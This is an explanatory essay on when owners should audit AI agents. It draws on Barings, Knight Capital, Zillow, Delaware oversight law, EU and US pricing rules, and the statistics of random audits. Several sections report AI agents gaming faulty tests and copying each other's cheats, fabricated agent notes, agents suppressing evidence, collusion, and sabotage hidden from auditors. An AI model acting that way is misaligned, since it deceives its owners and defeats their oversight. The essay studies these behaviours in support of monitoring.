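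Leeson's managers found reasons not to worry about his profits. Two of his superiors told the inquiry that they had attributed them to good communication between offices and a large flow of client orders. Peter Baring, the chairman, had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Davis (1995) writes in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* that senior managers believed Leeson had discovered a "money machine". But according to internal documents reported by The Independent, traders on the floor in Singapore knew that much of the arbitrage profit was fictitious.

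The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of its inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), in July of that year. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament the same day that the board thought managers should have regarded the profits as "abnormal and questionable" and examined them closely long before the collapse (Hansard, 1995).

Leeson's requests for cash were a clearer warning than his reported profits. He needed money from London to cover his losing bets, and Barings sent $835 million in the first two months of 1995. From November 1994, most requests were for round sums, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. The inquiry considered an equal split on most days "beyond all possibility". The group treasurer had noticed the pattern and distrusted the figures, but blamed poor bookkeeping.

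Barings audited its Singapore office in a good year. In August 1994 its internal auditors warned that Leeson controlled both the trading desk and the back office, which records and settles trades. They recommended taking four duties away from him, but he kept all four. At the end of that year the hidden losses were about £208 million and the bank had around £350 million in capital, so it might have survived if its managers had found the losses then. By February 27, 1995, the losses had reached £827 million and Barings was in administration.

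High profits were only part of the explanation. Leeson's superiors disagreed about which of them was responsible for him, and few senior managers understood derivatives. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* adds that about half of the company's profits went into bonuses, so the people who should have questioned Leeson's results gained from them. The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that his authorised business also helped conceal his unauthorised trading, because genuine switching involves very large trades and large payments to the exchanges.

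Outcome bias can also distort judgments of Barings' managers, because everyone who studies the bank knows how it ended. If Japanese shares had risen in early 1995, people might have seen the same supervision as confidence in a gifted trader. But the criticism does not depend on hindsight, because the auditors gave their warning six months before the collapse, and anyone who read the bank's own reports could see that the profits were too large for the risk.

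### When a good result is a fair reason not to look

Baron and Hershey defend judging by results in some circumstances. The students in their experiments knew everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. Owners usually do not know what the agent knew or considered, and the result is a clue to it. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed can reasonably suspect bad decisions. Similarly, governments seldom set up inquiries into policies that worked.

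Results can also improve an owner's estimate of a risk. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of cards. Each draw is informative if nobody knows how many of the cards are red, but not if everyone knows that the deck is ordinary and each card goes back after the draw. An owner who has just installed an agent does not yet know how reliable it is, so a run of good weeks is some evidence that the agent can do the job.

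Owners have limited attention, which strengthens the case for auditing after bad weeks, at least for harms such as careless buying that usually lead to bad weeks. But an owner who has already read the records is in the same position as the students, and should judge a refusal to refund a customer the same way whether the week made $7,000 or $12,000.

Baron and Hershey add that judging by results is especially useful when decision makers have reason to deceive the people who evaluate them. An owner who cannot trust an agent's account of its conduct can still check how much money it made. But this works only if the agent cannot falsify the result, and Leeson controlled the records used to calculate his profits.

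When Barings' internal auditors asked for an experienced person to run the back office in Singapore, managers replied that there was not enough work there for a full-time treasury and risk manager. According to *Not Just One Man*, Singapore was then earning almost half of the bank's profits by the bank's own figures.

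## What happens once the alarm sounds

An owner who audits only after bad outcomes starts every audit late. In the earlier calculation, an agent overpaid for stock for about 15 weeks before profit fell far enough to trigger an audit. Waiting gives the owner better evidence that something is wrong, but the harm has longer to grow and the owner has fewer ways to fix it.

### Four controllers and a silent aircraft

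In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed a system called free flight. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and air traffic controllers would step in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods built a mock-up to see how controllers would cope with the job. They invited four working controllers, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience, plus an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher. The participants read mock pages from future handbooks, then worked through invented incidents together using maps and still pictures of radar screens.

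The wider series of studies included turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. In the incident that Dekker and Woods describe in detail, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft's radio failed, just after its pilot reported starting to climb. The aircraft's altitude equipment had failed too.

The group first tried to work out where the aircraft was going. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but it might already have climbed to 37,000. Some expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, while others expected it to carry on to its home base. One controller suggested asking the airline, whose staff might be able to tell from the engine settings whether it was climbing, but that would have taken a lot of coordination.

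Then they considered what to do, and each proposal was milder than the one before:

- **Take control of all incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart.** The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed.
- **Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance.** A controller dealing with an emergency could not listen to them all.
- **Take control of only the leading aircraft.** Nobody would know what the ones behind them would do, and the mixture might bring aircraft closer together.
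- **Warn incoming pilots about the silent aircraft.** The controllers could not say where it was heading, so the warning would be of little use.

Finally, one controller asked, "Do we have to do anything?" Another thought the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays. The controllers left the problem to the pilots.

Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. Early on, nobody knows which aircraft the problem will affect, so a controller has to restrict many of them, which slows traffic and is hard to justify. Later, the controller knows which few aircraft are involved but has to take them over completely, with little time, while the situation gets worse.

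Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene. Practitioners told Dekker and Woods that a late intervention often leaves controllers feeling "that was close", so they start to intervene sooner. But intervening early removes the evidence of whether the intervention was necessary, so controllers may gradually go back to waiting.

Letting a computer decide when to raise the alarm does not solve the problem either. If its threshold is low, the alarm sounds before the trouble matters much, and the computer lacks the controller's knowledge. If the threshold is high, the controller takes over a situation that is already deteriorating. In both cases the machine does all the work until the alarm, when the human has to take over all of it. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continually reports how much it is having to do to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can ask questions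 before taking over. For the shop, this could be a weekly count of the refund claims the agent refused and the suppliers it tried.

A threshold can also only detect what Dekker and Woods call an anomaly, such as two aircraft too close together. Someone still has to judge whether there is an exception, which depends on how well the agent is coping and is likely to cope as the situation develops. For example, if a supplier raises its prices, the agent may already have found a cheaper supplier by the time the alarm sounds. There is then an anomaly but no exception, and an owner who took over the buying might make things worse.

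Steelworkers had faced this problem twenty years earlier. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens, where supervisors of newly automated plants could see little of what the control system was doing. They did not know whether stepping in by hand would interfere with a correction the system was already making, and they often let problems escalate.

The controller experiment had six participants, an imaginary system and no time limit. It shows that experts can face this dilemma, but not how often they would or how much harm it would do. Pausing is also safer for the shop owner than for a controller, who would still have aircraft in the air. Even so, a firm that could have switched off its software lost a huge sum while looking for the fault.

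### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, the program that sent its orders to the exchanges malfunctioned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

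The program ran on eight servers. In the days before, a technician had copied new software to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a setting that switched this old code on. The code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting step in 2005 and never retested the code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders even after a customer's order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

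Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not tell where the trades came from, because the account holding the positions collected unmatched trades from several sources. Knight also had no rule about when to disconnect a faulty program, so its engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old code there too.

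From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the program and contained the error "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on the warning before the market opened or used the emails afterwards to find the fault.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses became too large.

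By the time anyone understood the fault, a review could do little about the loss. Knight could stop new orders, but it still had to get rid of the shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Its parent company merged with another firm, GETCO, within a year. The SEC required Knight to hire an outside consultant to review its controls, which could help prevent another failure. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders bought or sold at worse prices than they otherwise would have.

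One lesson for owners is to pause the agent before looking for the cause. Pausing loses some sales if the alarm is false, but it keeps the harm from growing while the auditor works.

### Zillow's five months

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. From 2018, its Zillow Offers business also bought, renovated and resold homes, using algorithms to estimate their value. Zillow aimed to roughly break even on each home, with a target range from a 2% loss to a 2% gain.

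In early 2021, Zillow's home-buying business was making 5.5% before interest. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) alleges that managers concluded Zillow was offering too little for homes and falling behind its rival Opendoor. It alleges that they then added automatic increases to the prices suggested by the algorithm and the company's own analysts. These increases allegedly averaged 4% to 8% between about the start of June and August, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's summary in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). The court let most of the case go ahead but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

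If the complaint is right, Zillow looked into an unusually good result and its managers took it as a reason to pay more. So even an owner who investigates unusually good results can draw the wrong conclusion from them.

| 2021 | Homes bought | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | 5.5% return on each home sold |
| April to June | 3,805 | About 5.8% return on each home sold |
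| July to September | 9,680 | $304 million write-down |

The return stayed high in the spring because Zillow recorded the profit on a home only when the home sold. Many of the homes it was selling then were ones it had bought before the increases, and prices had risen since. It had not yet sold the expensive homes. In the third quarter, Zillow sold only 3,032 homes, according to Michigan Public (2021). The complaint alleges that Zillow had also cut contractors' pay, and that they then turned down work, so unrenovated homes piled up. This would have delayed the sales that could have shown Zillow was paying too much.

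The complaint quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had raised concerns about prices in meetings and on the company's chat system, and that managers largely ignored them or told them the model was working as intended.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow at first blamed a labour shortage. On November 2, about five months after the alleged increases began, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. Besides the write-down, it expected to lose $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought but had presumably already agreed to buy. Each week of delay in the third quarter had added about 740 homes.

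Zillow could repair more of the damage than Knight could. It had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and the homes still had value. By early November it was trying to sell about 7,000 of them to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. But it planned to cut a quarter of its workforce, and its share price fell by 32% in two days. In October 2026, it agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investors' lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). A judge still has to approve the settlement.

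### Cheating that spreads among agents

At Knight and Zillow, delay let the losses grow. If a business's agents can see one another's work, delay may also let misconduct spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade, instead of reporting the fault or submitting correct code anyway.

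When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw that the team had accepted a cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

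An outcome-triggered audit usually finds misconduct after other agents have had a chance to copy it. Vaid tested something similar by adding a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Faster rejection seemed to work better. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

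Warnings also worked better if they came before the earlier cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the file already marked it as accepted.

The shop owner who reads nothing has not formally accepted anything, so the experiments without labels may be a closer match. In those, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 when there were labels. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat in every round. The others saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Without warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% by then.

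The harm did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When new agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. After finding misconduct, an owner may therefore do better to start a fresh agent than to tell the old one it was wrong. Erasing both agents' memories also ended the collusion in Cahyono's experiments.

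These results probably exaggerate how quickly misconduct would spread in a shop. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, so agents had a strong reason to copy any code that passed. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent that answers refund requests can usually do its job without cheating, but if it can read a colleague's old replies, it can learn an invented refund policy from them.

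### What an agent's records can establish

After the alarm, an auditor has to find out what happened and why. Zillow's chief executive blamed its loss on the difficulty of forecasting prices, while the investors blame managers who overruled the forecasts. To decide between these explanations for a given home, an auditor would need the algorithm's estimate, the analyst's figure and the final offer. If the company had kept only the final offer, the loss would be consistent with both.

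An AI agent can leave much fuller records than a team of managers. A complete log contains the agent's instructions, the text it processed, and every message and payment with the time, so an auditor can work out what the agent did, in what order, and with what information. For example, if the agent told a customer that a coat was not returnable two minutes after opening the shop's 30-day return policy, the auditor can see from the log that the correct answer was available.

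The log is less useful for things the agent did not do. It has no entry for a refund request that the agent never opened, so the auditor has to search the mailbox for messages without replies. The shop must also keep its logs long enough. If it deletes them after 30 days and the alarm takes 15 weeks to sound, the records of how the overpaying began are gone. In tests, some agents have also suppressed evidence.

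Asking the agent for an explanation is quick but unreliable. If a language model is asked why it refused a refund last month, it composes an answer from the text it has now, and may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The agent's notes can also be wrong. In 2025, the agent running a shop in Anthropic's office had notes describing a meeting with the company's security staff that never took place.

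The reasoning an agent wrote at the time is better evidence than a later explanation, but Vaid points out that it can still omit the real cause. For example, when researchers altered a pricing agent to make it collude more, other models could not detect the change from what it wrote.

A better way to find the cause is to rerun the decision with one thing changed. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid treated these explanations as weaker evidence than the experiments that gave agents the same cheat with different labels and counted how many copied it.

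The shop's auditor could do the same with a refused refund. Suppose the agent's instructions include a line about saving on computing costs. The auditor runs the original request 100 times with the full instructions and 100 times without that line. If the agent refuses 80 refunds with the line and 30 without it, the line clearly affects its decisions, whatever reasons the agent gives. But the auditor needs the same version of the model and the full text the agent originally saw, and has to work out which line to test. The agent might also recognise the rerun as a test and behave better.

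### An audit that stops at the loss

A fall in profit also affects what the auditor looks for. Ten months before its disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a trading system following a weekend exercise. It responded by limiting that system's hours, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding the test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but according to the SEC, Knight "reacted to the events narrowly" and did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC knew what had happened next, which may have made the omission look more obvious than it was. Still, a loss of that size was a good reason to check the other systems.

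Misconduct that raises profit is even easier to miss, because it cannot explain a loss. Suppose the larger online shop, which normally earns $100,000 a week, earns only $76,000 one week. The agent has overpaid suppliers by $34,000 and gained $10,000 by refusing valid refunds. The owner is looking for the cause of a $24,000 shortfall and may stop after finding $24,000 in overpayments. Cyert and March would expect the owner to stop there. Hindsight makes stopping more likely, because knowing that the week went badly makes the purchases look worse and the refund decisions look harmless.

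A more careful owner would add up the overpayments and find that they exceed the shortfall by $10,000, so something else must have raised profit. But the shop's profit often varies by $10,000 from week to week, so the owner could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. To discover the refused refunds, someone has to read the refund correspondence, which seems unrelated to the loss.

If nobody does, the audit will look like a success. The owner corrects the purchasing, and average profit rises to $110,000 because the agent is still refusing refunds. With the trigger still at $80,000, the next audit is more than 14 years away on average, as calculated earlier.

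## Whether the law lets an owner wait for warning signs

A shop's sole owner can leave its AI agent unaudited for years without breaking any general legal duty. Directors have less freedom because they look after other people's money. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have spent more than sixty years working out how long directors may wait for a sign of trouble.

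### From Allis-Chalmers to Blue Bell

The earliest of these rulings excused directors who supervised much as the shop owner does. Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment and had more than 31,000 employees. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), its board reviewed departmental profit targets once a year and left most prices to department managers. From 1956, some employees fixed prices and rigged bids with competitors. The directors first heard of it in 1959, from newspaper stories about a public power company that had received identical bids.

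Shareholders argued that the board should have had a system for catching such conduct. The court disagreed. It said that directors could trust their staff until something made them suspicious, and that they had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage". But price-fixing is unlikely to make a department miss its profit target, so the figures the board reviewed could hardly have made anyone suspicious. In 1937, the company had accepted government orders against price agreements. The court did not count these as a warning, because only three directors knew of them and all three had satisfied themselves that the company had done nothing wrong.

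The Delaware Court of Chancery, a lower court, narrowed this rule in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims arising from an investigation into whether it paid doctors to refer patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system. The system should cover legal compliance as well as business performance, so a profit figure alone would not be enough. Allen left the level of detail to the directors and said that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. He thought this demanding test probably helped shareholders, because it would make capable people more willing to serve on boards.

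The state's highest court adopted this test in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two routes to liability:

- **No system.** The directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls.
- **An ignored system.** The directors set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about problems.

On either route, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. The court treated this as disloyalty rather than carelessness. A Delaware company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

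The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that held accounts for two men running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. At least one employee was suspicious in 2000, but the fraud came to light only in March 2002, when the investors' monthly interest payments stopped. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions.

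The claim against AmSouth's directors still failed because the bank had a compliance system, even though it had not worked. A compliance officer briefed the board every year, a compliance department employed 19 people, and a board committee oversaw the programme every quarter. The court objected that the shareholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". Students in Baron and Hershey's study made a similar mistake when they marked down the doctor whose patient died.

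In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, a company that makes little except ice cream. Three people died in 2015 after a listeria outbreak at the company. According to the complaint, managers received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers had told the directors that a sanitation audit "went well", but listeria did not appear in the board's minutes until February 2015.

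Blue Bell's directors argued that managers regularly reported to them on "operational issues". The court replied that managers probably do this at every company's board meetings, and if that were enough, the duty would be meaningless. A board has to try to set up a system that covers the company's central compliance risks, which for an ice cream maker include food safety. The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

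### Why shareholders seldom win

Bad faith is hard to prove, and before shareholders can try, they must ask the board to sue or persuade the court that the board could not decide impartially, because they are suing on the company's behalf. In the Blue Bell case, a related claim against two managers failed at first because the shareholder had cast doubt on the impartiality of only seven directors and needed eight. The higher court also doubted the impartiality of an eighth, a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

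The Delaware Supreme Court has observed that most plaintiffs have to concede that the company had some kind of monitoring. *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes courts as more receptive to Caremark claims in recent years, but the claims still seldom succeed. In July 2025, an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial. It was perhaps the first such trial to involve a public company's director, according to a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day, so there was no ruling.

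### When the delegate is an AI agent

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers therefore have to argue from the older cases.

In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves the standard of bad faith unchanged but affects how each side proves its case. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, so they are not liable merely because software missed a problem. But they may be liable if they learn that the monitoring itself is failing and do nothing. Matera's examples of signs that it is failing include a drop in the number of alerts, and complaints from whistleblowers or regulators that don't match what the software reports.

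Suppose the larger online shop is a Delaware company and its directors see only weekly profit. While the agent refuses valid refunds, profit is high and the board gets no warning. The directors are fairly safe from liability under the second route, because they have no warning to ignore.

The first route is riskier for the directors. A profit figure is much like Blue Bell's reports on operations, and a court might decide that a retailer's treatment of its customers is a central compliance risk. The directors could probably protect themselves with a written refund policy, a manager responsible for it and a quarterly report to the board. AmSouth's directors won with a larger version of the same arrangement. But if the manager wrote the quarterly report from the agent's own summaries, it might not include any refused refunds. The directors would then have met their duty even though customers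 had still lost money.

The duty also applies to officers, such as a head of pricing, within their own areas of responsibility. Some lawyers would demand more than Delaware's courts have so far. The law firm Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that boards must look at AI risk across the whole enterprise, and that scattered checks by operating staff do not satisfy the duty. Akin sells legal services, and its view is not a court ruling. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that Europe's AI law calls into question courts' reasons for deferring to directors at all.

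### What the company owes its customers

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders. A customer who cannot get a refund has a claim against the shop itself and does not have to prove that any director acted in bad faith. AmSouth and Caremark both paid large sums although their directors had to pay nothing, and Allis-Chalmers pleaded guilty to crimes its board knew nothing about.

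Using software does not seem to change this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$800, and a small-claims decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but the reasoning would fit the shop's agent well.

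Ignorance can still help a company when the offence requires intent or an agreement. If pricing agents collude tacitly, for example, there may be no agreement for a court to punish. An owner who reads the records and then lets the practice continue could be in a worse legal position than one who never looked, which discourages auditing.

American criminal law gives companies some reason not to wait for warning signs. The Delaware Court of Chancery pointed out that federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 reward companies that have programmes to detect violations, report them promptly and remedy them. A company convicted of a federal crime can pay a smaller fine if it was already looking for misconduct.

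### The European duty to monitor

The EU AI Act requires monitoring before anything has gone wrong, but only for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, a business that uses a high-risk system, called a deployer, must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it operates, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the authorities and the provider, which is usually the developer. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after selling it.

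None of these duties depends on a fall in profit, but they do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for safety components in products that other EU laws cover.

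Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the deployer's duties and the rule that defines a high-risk system. The provider's duty to monitor after sale is in a later chapter, but it depends on that definition, so it probably has little practical effect before the same dates.

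The list of stand-alone high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, managing workers, education, policing, and judging whether a person is creditworthy. It does not include retail pricing, advertising or refunds, so the monitoring duties would not apply to the shop's agent or to software that sets petrol prices. They would apply to the shop if it also had the agent screen job applicants or decide which customers could be trusted to pay in instalments.

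### State laws on pricing algorithms

Several American states have passed laws on pricing software since 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* groups them by the data the software uses. California and Connecticut restrict some tools that use competitors' data, the practice at issue in the RealPage case. Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey and New York regulate prices based on a customer's personal data.

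California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). It covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more businesses use and that use competitors' data to influence prices. A business breaks the law if it uses one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if it coerces others into adopting the recommended price. An agent that only one shop uses would normally fall outside the definition. It is less clear how a court would treat many shops that use the same language model to read one another's prices.

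New York requires a notice that reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports that the attorney general can investigate complaints and seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and that a federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge to the law. The notice could prompt complaints from shoppers who would not otherwise know that a price was based on their data.

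In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a much broader ban, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones. It had not become law when PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* described it. In July New Jersey's governor signed a ban that covers groceries and other goods. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Connecticut's rules on personal data apply to shops that sell physical goods to consumers, but exempt loyalty programmes, broad discounts for groups such as veterans, and prices that follow supply and demand.

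These laws forbid certain pricing methods or require shops to disclose them, but the law firms' summaries do not mention any duty to monitor the software. The table applies the European and American rules to tasks an owner might give an agent.

| The agent's task | EU duty to monitor | State pricing laws |
|---|---|---|
| Set one price for everyone, based on costs and demand | No | Generally do not apply |
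| Set prices from customers' personal data | No | Notice in New York, restrictions in some other states |
| Follow a shared tool that uses competitors' data | No | May apply in California and Connecticut |
| Buy advertising | No | Do not apply |
| Decide refund claims | No | Do not apply |
| Screen job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 | Do not apply |

An owner may still need to audit to obey a ban. Suppose the small shop's agent starts using customers' browsing histories to set prices and doesn't add the notice New York requires. The owner would see only that profit had gone up. But if each price shown counts as a separate violation, penalties for 100 New York customers could reach $100,000, ten times the shop's normal weekly profit.

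### When paying afterwards is enough

Most business agents are thus subject mainly to liability, under which the owner pays if somebody is harmed and makes a successful claim. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two of his considerations usually favour liability. Owners tend to know more than regulators about their business's risks and the cost of reducing them, so they can choose better precautions if they expect to pay for the harm. Liability also costs less to run, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise careful firms too.

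The second advantage is also the main argument for outcome-triggered audits. A court hearing a damages claim examines conduct only after a bad outcome, and only if somebody has noticed the harm.

Shavell's other two considerations favour rules. Liability deters too little if the injured party may never sue or the owner could not pay the full amount. Injured people may not sue because they don't know about the harm, cannot trace it to the owner, or have lost too little to justify the expense.

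Suppose weekly checks on who can open the shop's customer files cost $7,800 a year. They reduce the yearly chance of a leak by 20 percentage points, and a leak would cost customers $100,000. The checks are worth making because they prevent an average of $20,000 of harm a year. An owner who always had to pay for a leak would make them. But if customers could trace only 30% of leaks to the shop, the checks would save the owner an average of $6,000 a year, which is less than they cost. The average saving would also be $6,000 if customers traced every leak but the shop had only $30,000 to pay them.

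Courts can correct for untraced harm by raising damages. If they trace 30% of cases, charging about $333,000 for each one would restore the incentive to prevent harm. This does not work when the shop has only $30,000, because it cannot pay the damages.

How far liability can replace rules therefore depends on the harm. Liability is hardly needed when an agent overpays for stock, because the owner bears the loss. A customer refused a $40 refund knows who is responsible, but will seldom sue over $40 unless many customers can sue together. The victims of a leak may never learn which shop exposed their addresses. Drivers who overpaid for petrol because of pricing software might have had no legal claim even if they had noticed.

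Shavell concluded that neither liability nor safety regulation is adequate alone and that society should usually combine them. In a companion model published the same year, he found that the best safety standard is lower when firms also face liability than when they face only the standard. A regulator could then require only basic precautions of every firm, and liability would still give firms with unusually high risks a reason to do more.

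## Audits that do not wait for bad results

Liability, like a profit trigger, does nothing about harm that nobody notices. To find such harm, an owner has to examine the agent's conduct in good weeks as well as bad ones. The six main ways to do this differ in which of the five classes of harm in the online shop they can detect.

| | Cuts profit now | Cuts profit later | Falls on other people | Raises profit | Corrupts the metric |
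|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with records the agent can't alter |
| Audits of unusually good results | No | No | No | Yes, if the gain is large | Yes, if the false gain is large |
| Second metrics | Yes | Yes | Only if a metric covers it | Yes | Yes, if the agent doesn't supply the figures |
| Standing holdouts | Yes | Yes, if they last long enough | No | No, the harm looks like success | Yes, for false credit |
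| Complaint channels | Seldom | Yes | Only if the victims find out | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Automated reading of every log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with records the agent can't alter |

"Yes" means only that the method can reveal the harm. Tacit price collusion is hard to detect with any of the six methods, because each price looks sensible by itself.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions are improper and the owner checks some of them at random. The chance of finding at least one improper decision is:

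chance of a find = 1 − (1 − share of improper decisions)^(number of checks)

If 1% of decisions are improper, 300 checks have a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of finding none of them, so the owner finds at least one about 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the share of improper decisions. That number doesn't depend on profit or the total number of decisions, so 300 checks work about as well for a shop that makes a million decisions as for one that makes 20,000.

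The owner needs more checks when misconduct is rarer or when reviewers sometimes miss it. If a reviewer recognises only half of the improper decisions in the sample, the owner needs about twice as many checks. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one improper decision.

| Share of decisions that are improper | Reviewer recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in five |
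|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 149,786 |

The last column is plausible. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave AI-assisted human auditors the records of research projects in which some of the work contained planted sabotage. They scored 21.9% at identifying what the saboteur had done, with half credit for a partial answer. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 37.1%. Hidden sabotage in a long research project is much harder to spot than a refused refund, so the shop's reviewer should do better, but probably not perfectly.

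An agent may have made bad decisions even if an audit finds none in a sample. If a reviewer checks 300 decisions and objects to none, the owner can be fairly confident that the reviewer would object to fewer than 1% of the agent's decisions. Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a panel of reviewers raised no false alarms on 38 honest runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extended to 9.1%.

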